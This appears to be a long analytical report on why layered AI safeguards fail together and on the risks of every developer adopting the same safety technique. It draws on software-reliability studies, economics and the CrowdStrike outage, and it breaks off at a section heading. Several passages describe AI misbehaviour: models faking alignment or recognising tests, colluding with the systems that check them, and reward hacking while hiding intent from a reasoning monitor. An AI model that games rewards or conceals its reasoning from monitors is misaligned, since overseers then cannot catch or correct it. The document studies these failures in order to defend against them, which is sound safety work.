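Suppose a tenth of situations are hard. Each of two safeguards fails in 91% of the hard situations and 1% of the rest, so each fails 10% of the time overall. Within each group, the two fail independently. Both then fail in 83% of the hard situations and almost none of the others, which comes to 8.3% of all situations. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give only 1%. Ten such safeguards would all fail in 3.9% of situations, while the same multiplication would give one in ten billion.

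Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed this model for computer programs that separate teams write to do the same job. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out its central quantity, θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. It measures how difficult that input is. For two programs written separately,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

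The first term is the joint failure rate given by the product rule, and the second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. In the example with two safeguards, these are 1% and 7.3%. A variance can't be negative, so under this model two programs fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

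Safeguards of different kinds can do better, because they may tend to fail in different situations. If the second safeguard in the example were unreliable in a separate tenth of situations, both would fail only 0.2% of the time, less often than if their failures were independent. A developer choosing between two techniques should therefore sometimes prefer the one that fails more often, if its failures overlap less with those of the safeguards already in place.

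### Experiments with separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped to build extremely reliable systems by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each answer. Estimates of how well this would work assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

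Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at two universities, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, which were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million more cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

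Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes, and the shared failures were not confined to students from one university. Programmers probably made the same mistakes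 because some parts of the task were harder than others.

Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on average in 700 cases per million, while groups of three that decided by majority failed in 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed in about 1 case per million. The extra programs cut failures by a factor of about 17, but anyone relying on the product rule would have expected the system to be some 40 times safer than it was.

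Supporters of the voting method had argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out in their reply that nobody had tested this claim in a controlled experiment. A group led by a NASA researcher had also collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one these supporters preferred, and again found that failures were not independent.

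In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case screening. More than one program failed in 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

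Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports in its abstract that groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Groups written entirely by one model achieved less than 30%.

These experiments support adding layers, but not multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they all fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviewed the research and similarly concluded that diversity clearly makes systems more reliable, but that it is hard to determine how reliable a particular system is. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argued that experiments can't establish independence at extreme levels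 of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that ten safeguards fail together no more than once in ten billion cases, a developer would need about 30 billion tests without a single joint failure.

### What happens when developers stack AI safeguards

Researchers have found the same pattern in programs that vote on an answer and in safeguards that each try to stop a harmful action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on the actions of AI agents, which can delete a company's database in a single step. The checks included fixed rules for detecting dangerous patterns in the text of a proposed action, and several language models used as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

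Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. The product rule predicts that 1.1% of those actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% that the product rule predicts.

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

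n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

Two fully independent layers give n = 2, while the two invented safeguards that both struggle with the same hard tenth of situations give n = 1.08. When Yang counted an action sent to a human for review as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four were equivalent to 1.65. The rules plus a single judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1, more than the four judges together. Judges from different companies overlapped almost as much as judges from the same company.

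A layer's score when tested alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the judges would have stopped every action it newly caught anyway. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group missed. This is good evidence that a weak layer can be worth having.

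Yang's results apply only to attempts that were not designed to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they were not written for, and a layer that misses that many adds little, even if it fails independently of the others. Even for the better pairs, Yang found no sign of correlation but had too little data to establish independence.

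Safety training and monitoring can overlap too. A monitor that flags a harmful request adds little protection if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how well seven monitors caught the requests that a model answered. Every monitor was better at catching the requests the model refused, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.4 for the four that read only the text. The model and the monitors seemed to rely on some of the same surface features to detect harm, so they missed the same requests. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than independent monitors would have.

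This overlap can be avoided. After Karne retrained one monitor on examples that separated harm from those surface features, the monitor caught 89% of the harmful requests the model answered, up from 24%.

The developer's estimate that the rival's technique would halve the risk depends on this kind of overlap. The 10% risk comes from harm that gets past the existing safeguards, so the technique would have to stop half of that harm to halve the risk. The rival may have shown only that it stops half of all lies by a model with no other safeguards. If the technique works but stops only a tenth of the harm that now gets through, the risk falls to 9%. With a 40% chance that it works, the expected reduction is 0.4 percentage points, less than the 1 point of drawbacks. The technique would have to stop at least a quarter of the remaining harm to be worth adopting.

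The company can get a rough idea of this quickly by collecting cases in which its model misled users despite the existing safeguards, then testing how a version with the rival's training behaves in the same situations. The test would leave out deception that the company has never detected, which is where its safeguards are most likely to share a weakness.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

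Dung and Mai tried to predict which alignment techniques would fail together. They compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's "safety tax", meaning its cost in money or performance.
- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
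- Models learn early in their development to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with the systems that are meant to check them.
- Narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

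| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes it is prone to |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they like | Capability, faking, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates answers using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
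| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation; safety tax unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model linked to ideas such as honesty | Faking, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Safety tax; capability and collusion unclear |
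| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Safety tax, generalisation |

The first three techniques share five failure modes, and two of them have exactly the same failure modes. They are cheap because developers can add them to the usual training process, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text and then from examples and feedback. They fail in similar ways because they inherit whatever can go wrong in that process and depend on someone being able to recognise good answers. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems by building systems differently, which makes them expensive.

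So the cheapest techniques may add the least to each other. The rival's anti-deception training is probably one of them, since it adjusts an existing model by rewarding some answers over others. It may fail on the same deception that the company's own training failed to remove. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that monitoring should ideally be uncorrelated with training, because a monitor is meant to catch what training missed.

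The most promising pair in the analysis is debate and representation engineering, whose only shared weakness is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has shown that debate can be built into a leading model. A company that already uses human feedback could also gain from adding representation engineering, which is cheap and shares only two of human feedback's five weaknesses.

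The published 2026 version is inconsistent on several entries. Its table, which this report's table follows, treats iterated amplification as safe from faking and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text counts extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks it as unclear. The closing discussion omits dangerous generalisation from the list for representation engineering, although the analysis calls it a key weakness. If the discussion were right, debate and representation engineering would share no definite weakness.

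These disagreements show how much the entries depend on judgement. Dung and Mai describe their work as exploratory, and they took no measurements. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions, and the table gives the same weight to likely and unlikely failure modes. It also leaves out monitoring and testing, which Dung and Mai expect to be useful additions because they work so differently. Developers can reasonably use the analysis to choose which combinations to test, but not to calculate risk.

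### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) defends relying on layers of imperfect safeguards. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay argues that before AI reaches the level of human experts, researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given training attempt will succeed, so developers should concentrate on detecting failures and trying again.

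The developer trains a model with existing methods and audits it in several ways at once, for example by studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries a different approach. It repeats this until the warnings stop, then releases the model and keeps monitoring it.

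According to the essay, no single audit is reliable enough, but about half a dozen "largely-independent" ones should catch any dangerous misalignment in systems of this kind. To pass them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal representations, and tell real opportunities from tests, while people regularly checked its work.

How much safety this provides depends on whether the audits miss the same misaligned models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, that each of six audits misses half of the misaligned models, and that aligned models always pass. If the audits are independent, a misaligned model passes all six 1.6% of the time, and a model that passes all six has a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. If the audits all miss the same models, a model that passes all six has a 33% chance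 of being misaligned.

How often training goes wrong also matters. If 90% of attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes six audits has a 12% chance of being misaligned if the audits are independent, and an 82% chance if they are perfectly correlated. A developer that needed nine attempts before a model passed should therefore trust the result less than one that needed two.

Anthropic acknowledges that each change a developer makes to the training in response to a warning slightly favours models that the audits can't catch. The essay suggests that a developer with a full set of excellent audits might go through thousands of rounds without much harm, while one with only two or three could be misled after a handful. Neither figure comes from an experiment.

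There are reasons to expect the audits to fail together. A model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, could pass every audit that only observes its behaviour. Several of the audits also work better when a model writes out its reasoning honestly, so they would all get worse if it stopped. The essay assumed that models would not become much better at reasoning without writing it down, but according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better at this.

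The essay sensibly recommends looking for shared failures by having researchers who know all the audits try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the audits need improvement, but failure is only weak evidence of safety, because there are many kinds of misaligned model they might not have thought of. The essay limits its argument to systems that are not far beyond human experts, and says the approach will probably become less reliable after that.

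### When an extra layer does harm

The case for adding an unconfirmed technique depends on the other safeguards continuing to work as well as before. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) describes two ways this can go wrong when a developer applies one defence after another. The second defence may overwrite the first one's changes, or it may remove a property of the model that the first one depends on. The rival's training could cause either problem in the company's existing model.

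OpenAI has documented a case of interference between training and monitoring. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), found that such a monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions and final answers caught 60%.

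The researchers then used the monitor in training, penalising the model when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. At first the model behaved better. With more training, it went on cheating but its reasoning no longer showed it. The monitor could not detect this cheating, so the developer had lost a working safeguard and gained little in return. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to give up some improvement in behaviour to keep their models' reasoning readable.

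Developers have since done something similar by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the programs that scored some recent OpenAI models during training could see the models' written reasoning. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Claude Mythos. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argues that this greatly reduces confidence in monitoring Mythos's reasoning. OpenAI investigated its own case and found little sign of damage, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. Limited exposure may therefore do little harm.

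The amount of pressure a monitor puts on the model seems to matter. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared several ways of using a monitor in training, from discarding the attempts it flagged to subtracting a penalty proportional to its score. It concludes that the signal has to be strong enough to discourage cheating but not so strong that the model mainly learns to evade the monitor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, discusses a milder case, in which a developer chooses among versions of a model partly by how often the monitor flags each one. It says any resulting loss will probably be minor and smaller than the benefit.

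Techniques can also strengthen each other. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made it easier, on all three sets of test questions, for monitors to predict from a small model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined filtering unwanted material out of a model's training data with a method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something dangerous. The combination resisted some attacks better than filtering alone. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new technique will help or hurt its other safeguards, so it should retest those safeguards after adding the technique.

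Extra layers can also do harm by taking up engineers' time. Suppose the engineers who would install the rival's technique could instead fix a known gap in the company's monitor, which would certainly lower the yearly risk from 10% to 7%. The rival's technique would lower it only to an expected 8%. If the engineers have time for only one, adopting the technique leaves users less safe than fixing the monitor would, though safer than doing nothing.

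Developers can also tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. Ten independent monitors that each flag 1% of harmless requests would together flag almost 10% of them, which could overwhelm reviewers or drive away customers. To avoid this, a developer has to make each monitor less sensitive. When Karne held the combined false-alarm rate to 1%, no pair in which either monitor could raise the alarm did better than the best single monitor, and all seven together did worse.

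Finally, a company may count an unconfirmed layer as if it were proven. Suppose it adds ten techniques, assumes that each fails 10% of the time, and calculates that all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If each technique has only a 40% chance of working at all, and always fails if it doesn't work, it fails 64% of the time on average. Even if the ten are independent, they will all fail together 1.2% of the time, more than 100 million times as often as the company believes. That is still far better than having no defences, but a manager who trusted the first figure might approve uses of the model that would be unacceptable at 1.2%.

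## When every developer relies on the same technique

So far only one company has had to decide what to do with the rival's technique. If the technique looks good, other developers will want it too, and they may all come to depend on it. For some dangers this would be a great improvement, because a single careless developer can cause harm that the careful ones can't prevent. But if the technique doesn't work, every developer will be unprotected at the same time.

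### Weakest link and best shot

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AI safety is a public good, meaning something everyone can benefit from without leaving less for others. A company pays for its own safety measures but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it tends to spend too little on them.

Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied two other rules. If x₁, …, xₙ are the separate contributions and X is the amount the community gets, the rules are

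weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both with a city under attack. The city's safety may depend on the lowest point of its wall if it has one wall of uneven height, or on only the highest wall if it has several.

Inventing a safety technique follows the best-shot rule, because once one laboratory finds a method that works, everyone can use it, even if every other laboratory failed. Using that method to protect the world often follows the weakest-link rule. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can try one model after another until one complies, so the technique does little good in four developers' models if a fifth developer's equally capable model lacks it. Gleave (2025) said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that for many risks we are only as safe as the least safe model.

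Other harms add up across developers. If chatbots mislead their users, each developer that fixes the problem protects its own users. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range. Between them, the worst or best contribution counts for more than the others but does not determine the whole outcome.

The rules also affect how hard people try. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can leave the work to somebody else, and Hirshleifer showed that the shortage of effort is worse than when contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the shortage is much smaller because anyone who slacks off lowers the result for themselves too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for these predictions in experiments with people.

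Under the weakest-link rule, the trouble comes from contributors who care less or face higher costs. In Varian's model, each contributor i chooses an effort xᵢ to maximise

P(X) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Here P(X) is the chance that the system works, vᵢ is what a working system is worth to that contributor, and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. In an invented example where P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), a contributor whose own effort decides the result stops adding effort when the chance of success reaches 1 − cᵢ/vᵢ. A careful developer with v/c = 20 would stop at 95%, and a careless one with v/c = 2 would stop at 50%. Under the best-shot rule, the careful developer does all the work and the system works 95% of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, it works 50% of the time, because the careless developer stops there and extra effort by the careful one would not raise the chance of success.

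In Varian's model, adding contributors with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may be more careless than every existing contributor. Gleave noted that the number of developers at or near the frontier is growing.

### The case for rapid, universal adoption

If the rival's technique works, every developer should adopt it soon. The rival has already made the discovery, and other developers can use it without taking anything away from the rival. For weakest-link dangers, most of the benefit arrives only when the last developer adopts the technique. If four developers adopt it in January and the fifth in June, anyone looking for an unprotected model can find one until June. Waiting for a test is therefore more harmful than in the earlier calculation, where a developer's delay exposed only its own users.

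If each developer decides for itself whether to adopt a safety technique, the least careful developer, whose adoption matters most, will probably not adopt it because it sees the least reason to. If the technique makes models slightly less useful, a developer that adopts it alone may also lose customers to those that don't. When all developers adopt it, none loses customers to another for this reason.

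Developers can also get stuck at a low level of safety that none of them wants. Under the weakest-link rule, each has reason to match the others' effort up to its own limit, so they will all do little if they expect little of one another. Varian shows that this problem disappears when contributors act in turn and can see what the others have done. The careful developers should therefore adopt early and publicly.

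Gleave wants researchers to turn their safety methods into best practices that developers in many countries can follow. Without international regulation, he argues, a technique should be so good that everyone wants to use it for their own benefit. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No law requires it, but a developer that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage.

RLHF also shows the weakness in this argument. It spread because it made models more useful, which doesn't prove that it makes them safe. Developers now share its faults as well as its benefits. Gleave mentions a 2023 experiment in which various models changed their answers to match the user's beliefs. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings is probably one cause. Users could see this fault, but a shared technique that failed invisibly would be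 harder to correct.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn that sharing safety work widely may spread dangerous abilities, because some of it makes AI systems more capable. The rival's anti-deception training seems unlikely to make systems much more capable, but a method for controlling teams of agents might.

### Five developers and one method

In a hypothetical case, five developers each use a different method to prevent deception, and each method has an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If all five developers relied on the same method, the chance that it would fail for all of them would be 20%.

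Suppose all five developers switch to a shared method that either works for all of them or fails for all of them. If testers have validated this method and it also has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that it fails for at least one developer and the chance that it fails for all five are both 20%.

The rival's technique has a 40% chance of being effective. If it is effective, it still fails 20% of the time, and if it isn't, it always fails. The overall chance of failure is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%.

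| What the five developers use | At least one fails | All five fail | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate methods | 67% | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| One shared, proven method | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| One shared method with a 40% chance of working | 68% | 68% | 3.4 |
| The same method after it passes the independent 90/10 test | 31% | 31% | 1.6 |
| The shared method with a 40% chance of working, plus the five separate methods | 46% | 0.02% | 0.7 |

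If one failure is enough for disaster, sharing a proven method cuts the risk from 67% to 20%, because the developers' failures happen together and there are more occasions when none of them fails. Correlation is an advantage here, although it makes several layers of protection less useful at a single developer.

Replacing the separate methods with the unproven technique raises the chance of at least one failure only from 67% to 68%, but it raises the chance that all five fail about two-thousandfold. Whether that increase matters depends on how much worse five failures are than one.

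For harms that add up, the relevant measure is the average number of failures. Sharing a proven method doesn't change that average, but sharing the unproven one more than triples it. The increase comes from replacing methods that usually work with one that probably doesn't, and it would be just as large if the five developers had each chosen a different unproven method.

In the last row, each developer keeps its older method alongside the shared technique, so it has a failure only if both fail. This is safer on every measure than using the separate methods alone, even though the shared technique is more likely than not to be useless. If the shared technique were proven, the chance of at least one failure would drop further, to 13%.

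### When five failures are worse than one

Five failures could be worse partly because no developer with working safeguards would be left to help. When only one developer's safeguards fail, another developer may be able to help. Its models could check the first developer's work for falsehoods, its engineers could supply a method that works, or customers could move to it while the first developer repairs the fault.

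The table gives the chance of disaster for different probabilities that developers whose safeguards still work can contain the other developers' failures. It assumes that no one can contain the failures if every developer's safeguards fail.

| Chance that survivors contain the failures | Separate methods | Shared, proven method | Shared, unproven method | Unproven method plus separate methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
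| 0% | 67% | 20% | 68% | 46% |
| 50% | 34% | 20% | 68% | 23% |
| 90% | 7% | 20% | 68% | 5% |

Separate methods are better than a shared, proven one only if the models that still behave well can contain the others' failures more than about 70% of the time. This seems plausible for everyday deception, because the damage is gradual and a competitor's more honest model could help expose it. It is much less plausible when one model helps someone carry out an attack, because the other four models' good behaviour can't undo the harm.

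Shared use could also hide the failure. If two developers use the rival's training and three don't, a difference in how often their users report being misled is weak evidence about whether the training works, because the companies also differ in their models, customers and record-keeping. If all five adopt the training, even that comparison is impossible, and a useless technique could remain in place for years. Any developer can avoid this, at some expense, by keeping a version of its model without the training and comparing the two.

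If survivors can't help and the developers lose no useful comparison, relying on the same technique adds almost no danger. For weakest-link harms, the only remaining difference is between 67% and 68%. Replacing a method that works with one that probably doesn't would still be unwise, but equally so whether or not other developers did the same. In those conditions, everyone should adopt a proven method quickly, without worrying that it makes developers too alike.

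The 0.03% figure also assumes that separate methods fail independently, which is unlikely when developers hire similar people and train similar models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is unusually hard to control, and that each developer's own method fails 92% of the time if it is and 12% of the time if it isn't. Each method still fails 20% of the time overall, but all five now fail together 6.6% of the time. Replacing them with the unproven technique would multiply that chance by about ten instead of two thousand.

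### How a technique spreads without proof

Developers can all end up relying on a technique that none of them would trust if they pooled their evidence. In 1992, economists explained in two separate papers how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of people choosing between two restaurants. They initially think restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, but nearly all of them then hear privately that B is better. The first person to choose has heard that A is better and goes there. The second has heard that B is better, but sees the first person's choice and infers what that person heard. The two reports cancel out, which leaves the slight initial preference for A, so the second person also goes there. The third learns nothing from the second person's choice, so they face the same decision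 and also choose A. Everyone ends up at A, although their combined information strongly favours B.

An informational cascade begins when a person does best by ignoring their own evidence and copying earlier people (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*).

Here is a version of their model with invented numbers. Five developers decide in turn whether to adopt a technique that they initially think has a 50% chance of working. Each runs a quick private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each can also see what the earlier developers chose, but not their test results. A developer adopts the technique if it is more than 50% confident that the technique works, and tosses a coin if it is exactly 50% confident.

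| Developer | Its own test | Confidence that the technique works | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Positive | 70% | Adopts |
| Second | Positive | 84% | Adopts |
| Third | Negative | 57% | Adopts |
| Fourth | Negative | 57% | Adopts |
| Fifth | Negative | 57% | Adopts |

The third developer knows that the first had a positive test, because the first would not have adopted the technique otherwise. The second probably had a positive test too, but it may have had a negative one and adopted on a coin toss. From these two adoptions, the third developer can therefore be 75% confident that the technique works. Its own negative test lowers that to 57%, which is still enough to adopt.

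The third developer would also have adopted the technique after a positive test, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision. The fourth and fifth therefore reason as the third did, and all five adopt the technique even though three of their five tests were negative. If they had shared their results, they would have been 30% confident that it worked and would have rejected it.

This agreement could badly mislead an outsider. Five positive tests would justify 99% confidence, but five adoptions reached in this way justify only 75%. When many developers decide in turn, a useless technique ends up in universal use about 25% of the time. If 25 developers instead pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would adopt a useless technique about 2% of the time.

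The order of decisions also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the person with the best information goes first, everyone else may simply follow. Smaller AI companies may likewise adopt a technique because a leading laboratory has, especially if they can't afford good tests and would rather leave testing to others. Even if many companies adopted the technique this way, they would all be relying on one laboratory's judgement.

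Tonsillectomy may be an example of a cascade. For decades, doctors routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children, although no controlled studies had shown that most of them needed the operation. In England in 1938, doctors in some regions operated at half the national average rate and in others at three times that rate, and only local medical opinion seemed to explain the difference. A cascade would produce this pattern, since a few early decisions could have set the custom in each region. But Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that other pressures to conform may have influenced the behavior in their examples.

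Developers often publish research and talk to one another, which makes cascades less likely than in the model. Their AI systems also differ, so one company's choice is weaker evidence of what will work for another. A company may also copy its competitors for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as the expectations of customers or regulators.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade is fragile because it rests on little evidence. In the example, suppose somebody publishes one negative result from a test that is also right 70% of the time. The next developer is then 57% confident before running its own test. A positive result raises this to 75% and a negative one lowers it to 36%, so the developer's own evidence matters again.

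A more accurate test can end the cascade immediately. If the technique fails the independent 90/10 test, confidence drops from 75% to 25%. Even a positive private test would then raise confidence only to 44%, so no other developer should adopt the technique.

Occasional public evidence makes a group much more likely to settle on the right choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when 1,000 people decide in turn, each with private information that is right 75% of the time. The group settles on the right choice 81% of the time if people see only one another's decisions, and 98% of the time if an average of ten independent pieces of information of the same quality also become public.

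A cascade can also break when someone with unusually good information arrives late and goes against the crowd, because later people can learn from that choice. People may also start to think for themselves if they suspect that circumstances have changed. A new generation of AI models should make every developer suspect this, whether or not the technique has stopped working.

Developers could also prevent a cascade from starting. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said. Similarly, a standards body could ask several developers to submit their own test results before any of them announces a decision.

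Cascades can also hold back good techniques. Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941 had known about it for an average of nine years before planting it. If a few influential AI developers reject a technique after poor tests, others may ignore their own favourable results.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure in July 2024 shows what can happen when many organisations rely on one protective product. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update was meant to collect information about possible new kinds of attack, but it made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly.

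CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between two parts of the software. One part was designed for 21 inputs, but the other supplied only 20. Several rounds of testing missed this because the test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The 19 July update made the program try to read the missing input, which crashed the computer. A separate checking program had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

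TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Yet it caused major disruption because the organisations using the product included hospitals and airlines, which many people depend on. Similarly, a safety technique used by only a few AI companies could affect most people who use AI.

Differences between systems limited the damage. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*, computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working. An organisation with some such computers could continue part of its work, just as an unaffected developer might help when others fail.

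The outage also suggests that the speed of a change can matter more than how many people use the product. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, checking the effects on a small group of computers before moving to a larger one. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. All customers can still end up with the same update, but a fault should appear while most computers are running the old version. Developers could likewise adopt a shared safety technique a few months apart, although for weakest-link dangers this leaves the last adopters unprotected for longer.

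The comparison with AI has limits. The computer crashes were obvious, and about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July. An anti-deception method that didn't work would not crash anything, so developers might keep trusting it. The outage also doesn't prove that CrowdStrike's customers were wrong to use its product. To show that, someone would have to estimate how many attacks it had stopped and what the alternatives would have done.

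### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers have studied hiring, lending and other areas where many organisations use the same software to make decisions. They call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). When many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone together can end up worse off, even if it is more accurate than what each had before, because they now make the same mistakes.

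A better tool can have a worse effect when everyone uses it. In an invented example, two employers each wrongly reject 15% of good applicants, independently of one another, so about 2% of good applicants are rejected by both. If the employers switch to a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects only 10%, each makes fewer mistakes, but both reject the same 10%.

The result depends on applicants having a second chance. When employers use different methods, one can correct another's mistake. Similarly, a surviving AI developer might contain another's failure. If applicants have no second chance, the more accurate algorithm is better.

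Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question parts of the case against monoculture, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 result. They warn against a quick analogy with farming, and doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. They also find that considerations about people's agency count both for and against monoculture. So even in hiring and lending, where researchers have studied the question for years, it would be a mistake to assume that variety is always safer.

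Variety may also be hard to get. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models acting as agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more likely to go wrong together than two weaker models from the same company. Using more suppliers therefore didn't remove the main source of correlation. The study leaves open whether the same is true outside finance, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software security, also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If AI agents invent most safety techniques, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, five developers with five separate methods may have less variety than they think.

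*When Shippers Become Algorithms* adds that correlated choices need not last. In its simulated freight market, AI agents at first crowded into the same choices, but prices, capacities and ratings then changed in response. How long the crowding lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part. AI developers could have similar feedback if they had to report failures to one another, so that a fault at one changed what the others did.

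### A minimum standard and a shared tester

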